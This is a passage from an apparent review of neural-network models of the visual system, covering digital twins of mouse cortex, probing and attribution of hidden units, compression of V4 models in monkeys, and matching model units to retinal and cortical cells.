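- A transformer predicted single neurons better than the convolutional twin and had the same fault, as did a task-trained surrogate built on an image classifier.
- Training on the correlations between neurons, instead of on their individual responses, raised α to 0.93. That was still too low, and predictions of single neurons became much worse.

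Making the twin less sensitive during training did work. One method was dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Switching off 40% of units raised α to 1.06. Shifting, rotating and rescaling the training videos also raised it. Both methods made single-neuron predictions less accurate, and dropout did not correct the exponent for striped patterns, for which the twin's tuning curves were also wrong.

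This trade-off makes it hard to say which twin is better. The more accurate one is the obvious choice for finding a neuron's most exciting input, but its exaggerated sensitivity to fine detail would mislead anyone studying how easily the population distinguishes similar images. The corrected twin is not necessarily more faithful in other respects, because dropout was adjusted only to correct α, and many different arrangements of points have the same α.

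### Object identity across visual areas

Liscai and colleagues also tested whether the twin reproduced a difference between visual areas. In earlier experiments, mice watched films of objects that moved, rotated and changed in size and lighting, and researchers used a linear classifier, or linear probe, to identify each object from the recorded neurons' activity. The classifier did best with the anterolateral area (AL), followed by the lateromedial area (LM), V1 and the rostrolateral area (RL).

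The original twin made objects about equally easy to identify in all four areas. Twins with a corrected exponent placed LM above V1 and V1 above RL, as in the mouse, but put AL at the bottom instead of the top. All the twins made objects easier to identify than they are from real recordings, as is partly expected because a twin's predictions contain no trial-to-trial noise.

One explanation is that every area's neurons in the twin read from the same final layer of the core, whereas in the brain the higher areas receive signals that have already passed through V1. Luconi, Liscai and colleagues (2025), in *Anatomically inspired digital twins capture hierarchical object representations in visual cortex*, therefore connected each area to a different depth of a shared core. Existing twins reproduced simple differences between areas, such as larger receptive fields in higher ones, but not the differences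 in how they represent object identity. The new readout predicted the latter significantly better than the standard design, and also better than changes to the architecture, the loss or the regularisation (restraints on training such as dropout).

Sharing a core seems to matter as well as depth, because when Liscai and colleagues trained a separate network for each area, the areas differed more but still came out in the wrong order. The improved twin shows that a known anatomical order helps to explain the recordings. It is not independent evidence that mouse cortex is organised as a hierarchy, because the experimenters chose which area reads from which depth.

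### Eight twins compared from the inside

The studies by Liscai, Luconi and their colleagues examined predicted responses, while Lima and colleagues applied the same kinds of measurement to the hidden layers of their eight twins. The recordings came from three mice that ran freely around an arena. The team trained each design with three random seeds.

Each twin received five video frames, 48 milliseconds apart. A visual encoder turned each frame into 108 numbers, a recurrent layer of 512 units combined the five frames, and a separate readout for each mouse predicted the activity of that mouse's neurons in the next time step. Only the encoder differed between the eight designs. One encoder was a simple convolutional network with three blocks of layers, from an earlier twin of freely moving mice, and the other seven were adapted from image classifiers.

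The team then froze the twins and trained linear probes on three tasks:

- **Orientation.** The probe sorted still striped patterns into eight orientations, using the encoder's 108 numbers. The test patterns differed from the training patterns in properties such as stripe width and blur.
- **Contrast.** The probe detected whether a faint striped patch had flashed against a noisy background, using the recurrent layer. The score averages accuracy over contrasts from zero to full.
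- **Motion.** The probe judged which of two directions a field of dots was moving in, also using the recurrent layer. The score averages accuracy over different proportions of dots moving together.

| Encoder | Neural prediction (correlation) | Orientation (chance 0.125) | Contrast (chance 0.5) | Motion (chance 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| Simple convolutional | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
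| ResNet | 0.484 | 0.615 | 0.868 | 0.515 |
| MobileNet | 0.473 | 0.620 | 0.820 | 0.505 |
| EfficientNet | 0.466 | 0.548 | 0.880 | 0.514 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |
| ShuffleNet | 0.394 | 0.411 | 0.704 | 0.510 |

Twins that predicted neurons better generally supported better probes. Across the eight designs, neural prediction correlated at 0.88 with the contrast score, 0.79 with orientation and 0.69 with motion. But twins that predict neurons about equally well can still differ on the probes, as SqueezeNet and the simple convolutional network did earlier. RegNet and AlexNet are also almost tied on neural prediction, but RegNet scores 0.601 on orientation and AlexNet scores 0.405. AlexNet does better than RegNet on contrast and motion, so neither twin contains more visual information overall.

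The motion scores are all low, perhaps because of how the team measured them. The network processed each 80-frame film in blocks of five frames, but the probe received only the state after the last block.

The average orientation selectivity of a twin's encoder units was a poor guide to how well a probe could read orientation, correlating at only 0.31 with the twin's orientation score. This makes sense because many weakly tuned units can together specify an orientation precisely, while strongly tuned units can't do so if they all prefer the same angle. Single-unit responses were more closely related to the contrast score, which correlated at 0.83 with the contrast at which a typical unit reached half its maximum response.

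Lima and colleagues recorded the 512 recurrent units' responses to 5,000 clips and fitted the eigenspectrum's exponent, α, over dimensions 20 to 200. More accurate twins had lower exponents, closer to that of mouse V1, with a correlation of −0.81 between accuracy and α. All the exponents were still higher than the mouse's, so the hidden activity was concentrated in too few dimensions.

This looks like the opposite of what Liscai and colleagues found, since their twin's α was too low and correcting it made predictions worse. But they measured predicted responses to still photographs, while Lima and colleagues measured hidden units' responses to video from a freely moving mouse. The readout can also change the exponent by weighting some hidden dimensions much more heavily than others. We can't infer from either team's result what exponent the other team's twins would have had at the stage that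 team didn't measure.

### How far eight designs can carry a correlation

With only eight points, a correlation is very imprecise. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.46 to 0.98 for contrast, 0.19 to 0.96 for orientation, −0.03 to 0.94 for motion and −0.96 to −0.25 for α. The signs are probably right for contrast, orientation and α, but the data can't establish that one link is stronger than another. Lima and colleagues report p < 0.001 for α, but a correlation of −0.81 over eight points gives about 0.015. They may have calculated it from all 24 training runs, which would wrongly count three runs of the same design as three independent designs.

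One weak twin, ShuffleNet, also strongly influences the contrast correlation, which falls from 0.88 to 0.71 without it. ShuffleNet has the worst neural prediction and the worst contrast score by a clear margin.

The intervals also wrongly assume that the eight encoders are a random sample of possible designs. Most come from image classification, and they differ in depth, size and how they combine information across the image. A design that happens to train well on small, low-resolution videos could score well on everything without its orientation information contributing to its neural predictions. Lima and colleagues therefore describe the correlations as trends within one family of models. The differences between equally accurate twins are stronger evidence, because even one convincing pair shows that accuracy does not determine what a probe can decode.

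### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may never use it. Suppose a hidden layer has two units and the second one carries orientation. If every modelled neuron's readout gives that unit a weight of zero, a probe will identify orientation perfectly, but deleting the unit will not change any predicted response.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale in Lima and colleagues' twins. The readout computes a weighted sum of the 512 recurrent units for each neuron, so some directions of hidden activity cannot affect the predictions for a mouse with fewer than 512 recorded neurons. The orientation probe took its input from the encoder, which comes before the recurrent layer, so the recurrent layer could have discarded what the probe found. A network may also carry orientation without training, because randomly chosen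 filters already respond differently to different angles. Testing an untrained copy of each twin would show how much of the 0.776 came from training, but Lima and colleagues report no such comparison.

Finding out whether a twin uses the information requires removing it. If p is the direction a probe relies on, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · p) p

is the same activity with that direction erased. A probe that sorts patterns into eight orientations relies on up to seven directions, and the experimenter would erase them all. If predictions on held-out video then become clearly worse than after erasing the same number of random directions with similar variance, the twin was using them. If predictions hardly change, the information either was not used or was also available elsewhere in the layer, which a new probe trained on h′ could check. Lima and colleagues did not run this test. Freeman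 and colleagues ran something close to it when they silenced latents in their decoder of mouse recordings.

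## Reducing the network to a circuit small enough to read

Erasing a direction of hidden activity can show that a twin relies on it, but to explain how the twin turns an image into a firing rate, a researcher has to follow the computation from unit to unit. Most surrogates have far too many units to trace this way. Attribution and compression both reduce the number. Attribution splits a single response into contributions from the hidden units, so the researcher can keep the largest and ignore the rest. Tanaka and colleagues applied it to a network model of the salamander retina. Compression trains a much smaller network to reproduce the responses of a large one, as Cowley and colleagues did for area V4 in macaques.

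### The retinal network and four puzzles

The retinal network predicts the firing of ganglion cells from the last 40 time steps of a film, each a grid of 50 by 50 points. It has three layers:

1. The first layer has eight filters, each covering 15 by 15 points and all 40 time steps. The network applies every filter at 36 by 36 positions. The units that share a filter form a channel, which the team treats as a type of cell.
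2. The second layer has eight more filters, which combine all the channels within patches of 11 by 11 positions.
3. The third layer computes each ganglion cell's firing rate as a weighted sum of the second layer's outputs.

Every unit replaces a negative total with zero before passing it on. Only the first layer's filters extend over time, so any memory of earlier events has to come from them. The first two layers contain about 80,000 weights, which is few for a deep network but too many to read one by one.

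The network learned from natural films alone, yet it also reproduces the retina's responses to eight classes of artificial stimulus. Tanaka and colleagues set out to explain four of these responses:

- The omitted-stimulus response is the burst that follows a missing flash. For trains of 6 to 12 flashes a second, the delay from the last flash to the peak of the burst is proportional to the interval between flashes, so the retina must keep some trace of the rhythm.
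- In latency coding, a larger change in contrast makes the cell fire sooner.
- In motion reversal, a moving bar that suddenly turns back triggers a burst. The burst comes at a fixed delay after the turn, for turns anywhere within 110 micrometres of the receptive field's centre.
- In motion anticipation, the peak of activity across the ganglion cells shifts forward in the direction of a moving bar, which makes up for the time the retina takes to process the image.

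Physiologists already had theories of each response, but according to Tanaka and colleagues, no other single model had accounted for all four along with responses to natural scenes.

### Dividing a response among hidden units

Measuring a hidden unit's contribution is difficult when the output has a threshold. Take a network with two hidden units and the output

F = max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1)

If z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, the output is 2. The classical receptive field uses the slope of F at a blank stimulus, where both units are at zero and the total is −1. A small increase in either unit leaves the output at zero, so both slopes are zero and both units are assigned a contribution of zero. At the actual stimulus, both slopes are 1, and multiplying them by the units' activities gives contributions of 2 and 1, which add up to 3 instead of 2.

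Path-integrated attribution, also known as integrated gradients, fades the stimulus in from blank to full strength and averages the slope along the way:

Aᵢ = zᵢ · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂zᵢ at αz) dα

Here α is the strength of the stimulus, from 0 to 1. In the example, the total is 3α − 1, which is positive once α passes 1/3. The slope is therefore 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so it averages 2/3. The attributions are 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 for the first unit and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for the second, which add up to the output of 2.

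For the retinal network, the same calculation gives

F(s) = Σ G_cxy(s) · (W_c ∗ s)_xy

The term (W_c ∗ s)_xy is the output of filter c at position (x, y) for the stimulus s, and the sum runs over all channels and positions. G_cxy is the average slope of the ganglion cell's response with respect to that unit, which Tanaka and colleagues call its effective weight. The contributions add up exactly to the firing rate if a blank stimulus produces no response, which the team assumes.

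The attributions depend on the path. If we switch the first unit of the example fully on and then the second, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then to 2, so each unit gets 1. In the opposite order, the second unit gets 0 and the first gets 2. The usual argument for the straight path is that it satisfies several mathematical conditions for a fair division, such as giving equal credit to units with interchangeable roles.

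The starting point also affects the attributions. When Tanaka and colleagues measured attributions to the stimulus itself, they tried starting from an unbroken train of flashes instead of a blank. The attributions then explained the difference between the two trains. Although four flashes were missing, the attribution was concentrated at the time of the first missing flash.

An attribution also differs from the effect of silencing a unit. Silencing the first unit in the example lowers the output by 2, and silencing the second lowers it by 1. These effects add up to 3 because the units together overcome the threshold. A large attribution makes a unit a good candidate for a reduced circuit, but the researcher still has to check that the circuit works without the other units.

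### From 10,368 contributions to a handful

With eight channels and 36 by 36 positions, the method gives 10,368 attributions for every moment of a response. Tanaka and colleagues reduced this number by using the symmetry of the stimuli. A full-field flash looks the same everywhere, so all the units in a channel receive the same filtered input, W_c ∗ s. Adding up their effective weights leaves one term per channel:

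F(s) = Σ G_c(s) · (W_c ∗ s), where G_c(s) = Σ G_cxy(s)

That leaves eight attributions. A moving bar looks the same along its length, so the units at each position along its path merge, leaving 8 × 36 = 288. Neither step changes the total.

As an approximation, the team then kept only the channels with the largest attributions and connected them to the ganglion cell through their effective weights. For the omitted-stimulus response, they looked for the smallest set of channels that still produced a large burst whose peak moved with the flash rate.

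The effective weights depend on the stimulus, so each reduced circuit explains responses to only a particular family of stimuli. Natural films lack the symmetry used in these reductions. The team suggests using principal component analysis for natural films and working backwards one layer at a time for deeper networks, but tested neither idea.

### Why a missing flash produces a burst

Two earlier theories attributed the omitted-stimulus response mainly to bipolar cells, which carry signals from the light receptors towards the ganglion cells. In one, each flash set off an oscillation in the bipolar cells, and the period of the oscillation adapted to the interval between flashes. Later recordings from these cells suggested that the period does not adapt. The other theory combined an ON pathway, which excites the ganglion cell when the light gets brighter, with an OFF pathway, which excites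 it when the light gets darker. This theory explained why the burst starts later after a slower train of flashes, but not why its peak also comes later.

The reduced network has one OFF pathway, which produces most of the small responses to the flashes, and two ON pathways, which produce the burst after the flashes stop.

The timing of the burst's peak depends on the shapes of the two ON filters. One peaks early and has a long tail, so it adds up the last flash and several before it, and it contributes more to the burst when flashes come quickly. The other peaks later and fades fast, so it responds only to the last flash and contributes equally at every flash rate. The burst therefore peaks earlier after a fast train, when the first filter's contribution is large, and later after a slow train, when the second filter's contribution dominates.

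Tanaka and colleagues offer this as a new hypothesis about the retina, in which the response arises from three bipolar pathways with different time courses. Drug experiments suggest that the response requires ON bipolar cells, which fits both this hypothesis and the older theory with one ON pathway. A sharper test would silence only the early ON pathway. If the hypothesis is right, the burst should remain, but its peak should no longer shift much with the flash rate.

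### Three responses with familiar explanations

For latency coding, the reduced circuit has a fast OFF pathway that excites the ganglion cell and a slower ON pathway that inhibits it. When the light dims, excitation arrives first and inhibition cuts off its later part. A larger drop in contrast brings stronger inhibition, which cuts the response off sooner. The following made-up numbers show the contributions over four time steps:

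| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drop, OFF pathway | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Small drop, ON pathway | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Small drop, total | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Large drop, OFF pathway | 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Large drop, ON pathway | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| Large drop, total | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

The peak moves from step 3 to step 2. If inhibition had only doubled, as excitation did, every total would have doubled and the peak would have stayed at step 3. In a circuit like this, inhibition has to grow faster than excitation for the peak to move earlier.

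The response to motion reversal also depends on two channels. One produces the burst, through units at many positions along the bar's path. With fixed weights, contributions from different positions would cancel just after the turn, and the linear-nonlinear model misses the burst. In the network, later nonlinearities quickly flip the sign of some effective weights, so the contributions add up. With this channel alone, the burst would come later for turns farther from the receptive field's centre. The other channel inhibits the cell more strongly when the turn is farther away, which cuts off the late part of the response and keeps the delay constant.

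Motion anticipation uses the same two channels. A ganglion cell starts to respond before the bar reaches the centre of its receptive field, because the field has some width. Inhibition that depends on the direction of motion then cuts off the trailing part of the activity, which shifts the peak towards the leading edge.

These three explanations resemble ones physiologists had already proposed: paired ON and OFF pathways for latency coding and motion reversal, and direction-dependent inhibition for anticipation. The agreement is good evidence for the method because nobody built these mechanisms into the network, which learned only to predict responses to natural films. The same three channels are enough to explain all four responses. However, Tanaka and colleagues judged the agreement themselves, and they describe it as only qualitative for the two moving-bar responses.

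We also don't know from this work whether the circuits depend on the particular network. The researchers hope that networks with different starting weights, designs and recordings would reduce to the same circuits even if they differed in other ways, but they leave testing this to future studies. They suggest searching for stimuli on which the full network and a simpler model disagree. Such stimuli could help experimenters choose between the theories with one and two ON pathways.

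### Building an accurate model of V4

Simple models predict the responses of V4 neurons poorly, so Cowley and colleagues first built a large model. They improved it by alternating between recording from monkeys and training the model.

The large model has 60 million parameters. *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, a 2023 preprint of the same work by Cowley, Stan and colleagues, describes it as an ensemble of 25 small networks. They all take input from the same middle layer of ResNet50, whose weights stay fixed, and the model averages their predictions. Each small network starts from different random weights and overfits the recordings differently, so averaging removes many of the errors.

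The team also used disagreements between the networks to choose what to show the monkeys next. After training the networks on all the earlier sessions, they searched 500,000 photographs for those on which the 25 networks' predictions differed most. The model's predictions were least certain for these images, so recording the responses to them was likely to be especially informative. They also showed "gaudy" images, in which every pixel's red, green and blue values are either zero or the maximum. For the same amount of data, training on these two kinds of image improved predictions for ordinary photographs more than training on randomly chosen photographs did.

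In the preprint, the training data came from 44 sessions with three monkeys and included about 78,000 different images. A typical session covered about 50 neurons and 2,000 images. The ensemble reached a median noise-corrected explained variance of 0.60 on four sessions kept out of its training.

The preprint reports an improvement of about 50% over existing task-trained models. *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's news release about the published paper, reports more than 30%. The choice of baseline may explain much of the difference. In one of the preprint's comparisons, task-trained models scored about 0.40, so a score of 0.60 is a 50% improvement. In another, the best of them scored 0.45, so the same score is a 33% improvement.

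### Distillation and pruning

A small network trained directly on the recordings did badly. In the preprint it explained only 11% of the explainable variance, because it overfitted the limited data. The ensemble could provide far more examples. Cowley and colleagues ran 12 million photographs through it and trained a small network to match its predictions for one neuron, by minimising

L = (1/n) Σ (r_small(sᵢ) − r_large(sᵢ))²

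In this formula, sᵢ is a photograph, n is the number of photographs, and r_small and r_large are the two predicted responses. Training a small network on a larger model's outputs is called knowledge distillation. The small network had five layers with 100 filters each, followed by a readout that added up the last layer's activity across the image.

The team then pruned the network, removing the parts that contributed least. They ran 5,000 photographs through it and ranked the filters in each layer by how much their activity varied across images. Working backwards from the readout, they removed as many of the least variable filters as they could while preserving at least 90% of the variance in each layer's output. Finally, they retrained what was left on the ensemble's predictions.

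The published models have about 12,000 parameters each, 5,000 times fewer than the ensemble. A typical model in the preprint had 164 filters, few enough to print in one diagram, while the ensemble had roughly 150,000. Across 219 neurons, the median explained variance fell only from 0.60 to 0.55. The compact models' accuracy on each neuron correlated with the ensemble's at 0.96, so compression does not seem to have failed for one particular kind of neuron.

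The published study also found that models of V1 and inferotemporal cortex, like those of V4, could be made much smaller. Du and colleagues built small models of mouse V1 in a different way, using recordings from up to 65,000 image presentations. They fitted a separate "minimodel" to each neuron, which let them shrink the second of the network's two convolutional layers without losing accuracy.

### Testing the compact models in monkeys

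Cowley and colleagues used the compact models to choose or synthesise images, then showed these to two monkeys in later sessions. Some were meant to drive a neuron as hard as possible. Others were adversarial images, made by changing a photograph only slightly but in the way that the model predicted would have a large effect. The average pixel changed by at most about 4% of its full range. In a further test, the team blurred the patches of an image that a model considered most important. These are the preprint's results:

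| Images shown to the monkey | Average change in firing | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 500,000 photographs | +137% | Random photographs |
| Synthesised to excite the neuron | +153% | Random photographs |
| Altered slightly to excite the neuron | +84% | Unaltered images |
| Altered slightly to suppress the neuron | −33% | Unaltered images |
| Important patches blurred | −46% | Unblurred images |
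| Random patches blurred | −4% | Unblurred images |

The adversarial and blurring tests are especially convincing. There are countless ways to change an image by a few per cent, and the changes chosen using the models moved the neurons' responses in the intended direction. Blurring random patches had little effect, so the models also captured which parts of an image the neurons depended on.

The models were much worse at predicting how strongly neurons would respond to synthesised images. They predicted far more firing for these than for the best photographs, but the neurons responded about equally to both. The coefficient of determination for the synthesised images was −26, so the mean squared error was 27 times the variance of the responses. This error is far larger than the modest shortfall in the mouse tests of invariance.

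The team also couldn't be sure they were recording the same neurons in each session, so they paired each neuron with the compact model that best predicted its responses to the other images shown that day. The results therefore apply to the best-matching neurons, which may not be the ones the models were fitted to. Like other closed-loop tests, these don't show how the model produces its predictions.

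### Shared filters and consolidation

The compact models have fewer filters in their later layers than in their earlier ones, the reverse of the usual pattern in task-trained networks. In the preprint, the first three layers typically kept about 50 filters each and the last layers only 5 to 10. In almost every model, the drop came between the third and fourth layers. Cowley and colleagues call this step consolidation, because the model combines many simple features into a few specialised ones.

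The early layers were also much more alike across models than the later ones. To see how much the neurons could share, the team trained a single network for all 219 of them, with common filters in the first three layers. Ten filters in each of these layers were enough to beat predictions from ResNet50, and accuracy began to level off at about 50. Replacing the learned filters with fixed random ones lowered the accuracy, so the particular patterns in the filters mattered.

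On this evidence, V4 neurons may differ mainly in how they combine a shared set of inputs. Cowley and colleagues predict that individual neurons in V1 and V2, the area between V1 and V4, contribute to many V4 neurons, and that each V4 neuron needs precise connections to balance its inputs. Anatomical tracing could test this prediction.

The later layers were still much narrower when the team pruned from the first layer forwards, so pruning from the last layer backwards did not cause the narrowing. The typical model kept 264 filters in this order, instead of 164. Because the number of filters depends on the pruning method, it is not a measure of a neuron's complexity.

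The similarity of the early layers is harder to interpret. All the compact models have the same design and learned from the same ensemble, which predicts every neuron from a common set of features. Models trained this way might develop similar early filters even if V4 neurons had separate inputs. The network with common filters shows that shared filters are sufficient for accurate predictions, but the brain may not use them.

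### How one compact model detects dots

To study consolidation in detail, Cowley and colleagues chose a compact model that responded strongly to small dots. They found no filter in its first three layers with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, which is the obvious design for a dot detector.

They removed one filter at a time and measured how much the model's preference for a certain dot size changed:

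DSI = Σ (r̃_ablated − r̃_intact)² / Σ r̃_intact²

DSI stands for dot size invariance. The sums run over dots of different sizes, and r̃ is the response to a dot minus the average response across all sizes. Suppose the intact model responds with 10, 50, 30 and 10 to four dot sizes. If removing a filter lowers every response by 5, the size preference is unchanged and the DSI is 0. If removing the filter makes every response 20, the preference is gone and the DSI is 1.

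Almost every filter in the first three layers had a DSI below 0.5, but one filter in the fourth layer had a DSI close to 1. The preference therefore seemed to arise when the fourth layer combined the output of several filters in the third. To find these filters, the team removed the third layer's 54 filters one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal made the least difference. They could remove 40 before the preference changed much. Of the last 12, six carried out a simple computation together and the rest seemed redundant or weak.

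The computation goes as follows:

1. The first two layers produce maps that mark the curved corners of a dot and any long edges.
2. Four filters in the third layer respond to the four corners with excitation, and two respond to long edges with inhibition.
3. The model adds the six resulting maps point by point and sets negative totals to zero.
4. The fourth-layer filter processes the result, and strong activity in its output signals a dot.

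A small dot produces a strong response because the four patches of excitation overlap and inhibition is weak. A tiny dot produces too little excitation. A large dot puts the patches too far apart to overlap, and its long edges add strong inhibition.

Overlap matters because the excitation at a point has no effect unless it exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and each corner of a dot contributes 1. The four corners of a small dot all contribute to the same point, giving 4, which exceeds the threshold by 2. The corners of a large dot contribute to four separate points, giving 1 at each, so none exceeds the threshold. The total excitation is 4 in both cases, but only the small dot produces an output.

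The model also responds more strongly to about three dots than to one or many. Removing any single early filter had little effect on this preference, which arose at the final readout. Some fifth-layer filters spread excitation broadly around the dots while others inhibit a smaller region in the middle, leaving a ring of activity around the group. The readout responds strongly when the ring fits within its receptive field. The ring is too small with one dot and extends beyond the field with many.

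This leads to the hypothesis that a dot-selective neuron in V4 receives excitation from neurons that detect curved corners and inhibition from neurons that detect long edges. To confirm that dot-selective neurons exist, the team picked five other compact models that looked like dot detectors and recorded from the neurons that best matched them. These neurons did prefer particular positions, sizes and numbers of dots. The model that the team took apart was not one of the five, because it matched a neuron in another monkey. The recordings show that V4 contains dot detectors, but testing the proposed circuit would require recording from their inputs or silencing those inputs.

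### What attribution and compression can each explain

Attribution explains why a network gives a particular response to a particular stimulus. It does not change the trained weights, so the reduced circuit is a simplified account of what the original network does. It works best when the researcher already has an interesting response to explain and the stimulus is simple enough to keep the contributions manageable. Explaining the response to another stimulus may require different channels or effective weights.

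Compression produces a complete model of one neuron that predicts the neuron's response to any image. A researcher can use the model to search for the neuron's preferred images, discover an unexpected response and then study that response. But a model with 164 filters still has to be dissected. Cowley and colleagues identified six filters behind a preference for dots, and think that others may deal with background textures or unwanted features. Path-integrated attribution would also work on a compact model, and could show how much each of the six filters contributes to the response to a given dot.

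### Whether a compressed model keeps the mechanism

Distillation gives the small network no information about how the large one works. The formula it minimises contains only the two models' outputs, so nothing requires their hidden units to do the same things. Two simple circuits show how different the insides can be:

Circuit 1: r = max(0, z) + max(0, −z)

Circuit 2: r = 2 · max(0, z) − z

Both circuits give the same r for every value of z, including r = 1 when z is 1 or −1. But when z = 1, the two parts of Circuit 1 contribute 1 and 0, while those of Circuit 2 contribute 2 and −1. Silencing the second part then has no effect on Circuit 1 but doubles the output of Circuit 2. If one circuit were distilled into the other, the mechanism would be wrong even if the outputs matched perfectly.

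Pruning alone preserves more of the original network, because the remaining filters keep their weights. But Cowley and colleagues pruned the distilled network and then retrained it, so the final model contains no part of the ensemble. The compression method can also affect which neural responses a model captures. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* compares compressed models of human fMRI data. In two participants, one method improved predictions mainly in the lateral part of V1, and another mainly in the central part.

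It may not matter much if a compact model loses the ensemble's mechanism, since nobody expects a V4 neuron to work like 25 networks attached to an image classifier. The compact model is useful because it gives physiologists a testable hypothesis about the circuit that produces the neuron's responses. Its small size makes the hypothesis easier to understand, but there is no reason to assume that evolution favored the circuit with the fewest filters.

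One easy check is to repeat the distillation from different starting weights. If the dot detector always combined corner excitation with edge inhibition, that would suggest its responses strongly constrain the circuit. If the arrangement differed each time, the preprint's circuit would be one of several possibilities, and experiments on the monkey's V4 would be needed to distinguish between them.

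## Matching model parts to real cells, cell types and wiring

The six filters in the V4 dot detector have no known counterparts in the monkey, so for now they explain only the model. Researchers need evidence tying a hidden unit to a cell before they can use it to make a claim about the brain. They can record from cells in the middle of a circuit and look for hidden units that respond like them, or compare each neuron's readout weights with its anatomy and connections. They can also fix the match before training, either by building the measured wiring into the network or by silencing a unit whenever they silence the matching cells in the animal.

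### Recording the cells in the middle

In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) trained the three-layer network of the salamander retina only on 26 ganglion cells from three retinas, with separate networks for each retina and for natural scenes and white noise. They then compared the hidden units with 43 interneurons recorded in other retinas. Seven of these were bipolar cells, 26 were amacrine cells (interneurons that mostly inhibit their targets) and ten could have been either.

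The interneurons had responded to a flickering checkerboard, so the team showed the same checkerboard to the network. For each cell, with voltage v over time, they looked for the hidden unit with the largest value of

|corr(v, z_cxy)|

Here z_cxy is the activity of the unit in channel c at position (x, y). The search covered all 16 channels in the first two layers. The team read each unit's activity before its threshold because the electrode was in the cell body, and a bipolar cell applies its threshold later, at its output terminal. This comparison is stricter than the usual one for task-trained networks, which compares each neuron with a weighted sum of many units.

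Every interneuron had a channel that correlated strongly with it, but only around one location. The paper shows the correlations as histograms and gives no average. The hidden units came close to the paper's ceiling, which is the best match between one recorded interneuron and another.

The ceiling is approximate. The team recorded each interneuron at a different position relative to the checkerboard, so to compare two cells they had to fit a model to one of them and shift the stimulus. Errors in that model would lower the ceiling. Also, if a cell's type was rare, the other 42 cells might not have included another of that type.

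Picking the best unit from many candidates also inflates the match. With 36 by 36 positions in the first layer and 26 by 26 in the second, each cell had 15,776 candidates. If M candidates are unrelated to a cell and the recording has n independent time points, the largest chance correlation is roughly √(2 ln M / n). This is only 0.14 for 1,000 time points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain strong matches.

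A more serious possibility is that the resemblance is generic. Many retinal cells have a centre, an opposing surround and a brief response, and almost any network that predicts ganglion cells might develop filters like that. Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran several controls that bear on this:

- Networks that started from different random weights developed very similar channels, which matched the interneurons about equally well.
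- When the team allowed the network more channels, the ones that resembled recorded interneurons appeared first.
- The channels that best matched interneurons were also the ones that recurred most closely in networks fitted to other retinas.

These results suggest that a network needs something like the recorded interneurons inside it to predict the ganglion cells. An untrained network would be a useful further control, but the team doesn't describe testing one. A simpler two-stage model provides some support. Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, fitted it to 40 minutes of responses to white noise and found that its internal units matched properties of bipolar cells.

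The match between units and cells covers their responses but not their layers or connections. Some amacrine cells resembled units in the first layer, where one would expect bipolar cells, and the 2023 team does not claim that each layer corresponds to a class of cell. A unit in the network can excite some targets and inhibit others, while most retinal interneurons do only one or the other. The network's units also had stronger surrounds than the cells.

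Most of the recorded interneurons were OFF cells, so there is less evidence for the ON channels. This matters for the burst after a missing flash, which the 2023 analysis attributes to two OFF channels and one ON channel, whereas Tanaka and colleagues had found one OFF and two ON.

### Readout weights as a fingerprint

The cortex has no small set of interneurons between the input and the recorded cells that could play the same role. But a digital twin's readout weights already describe each recorded neuron. Wang and colleagues call a neuron's 512 weights its functional barcode because they summarise which of the core's features drive it, but not where in the visual field it responds to stimuli.

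They tested whether the barcodes carry information about anatomy, which the twin had never received. The test used the mouse whose wiring the MICrONS project mapped. A simple classifier identified a neuron's visual area from its barcode with 68% accuracy (chance was 25%), averaged over four areas so that large areas did not dominate. For 11 types of excitatory cell, defined by their shape, accuracy was 32% (chance was 9%).

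The cell types lie at different depths, and microscope images get noisier with depth, so the classifier might have used this noise to tell the types apart. Wang and colleagues therefore compared a classifier given only the imaging depth with one given both the depth and the barcode. The second did significantly better (P < 10⁻⁹). With so many neurons, even a small improvement can produce a tiny P-value, so the result shows that function carries information about cell type beyond depth, but not how much.

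The weak link between function and shape makes more sense if V1 neurons do not fall into neat functional classes. *Digital twin reveals combinatorial code of non-linear computations* reports that excitatory neurons in mouse V1, when clustered by their barcodes, formed a continuum with around 30 modes, or regions where barcodes were especially common. Neurons in each mode shared a preferred kind of stimulus and a set of nonlinear properties. These properties include surround suppression, in which a pattern outside the receptive field reduces the response, and cross-orientation inhibition, in which adding stripes at a second angle reduces it.

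Properties such as surround suppression and cross-orientation inhibition occurred independently of each other, in every possible combination. This suggests that there isn't one cell type for each computation.

Dyballa, Rudzite and colleagues (2024) compared mouse retina with mouse V1 in *Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy*. They found that retinal neurons sampled visual features discretely, while V1 neurons represented them continuously. If so, matching hidden units to cell types is a reasonable goal in the retina, but a hidden unit in a V1 model may have no functional type to match.

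Barcodes also have a technical weakness. A twin's predictions depend on the product of features and weights, so they don't determine the weights on their own. Suppose a core has two features, and two neurons have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the weights:

cos θ = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of zero. If we halve the first feature and double every weight attached to it, the predictions stay the same, but the weights become (2, 1) and (2, −1) and their similarity rises to (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Training usually favours some scalings over others, but conclusions drawn from barcodes are safer when a measure based on the twin's outputs also supports them.

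### The like-to-like rule in MICrONS

Ding and colleagues used both kinds of measure to ask whether neurons that respond alike are more likely to connect. Earlier studies had found this like-to-like rule, mostly within a single layer of V1. The MICrONS volume also includes three higher visual areas, so they could test the rule across layers and between areas.

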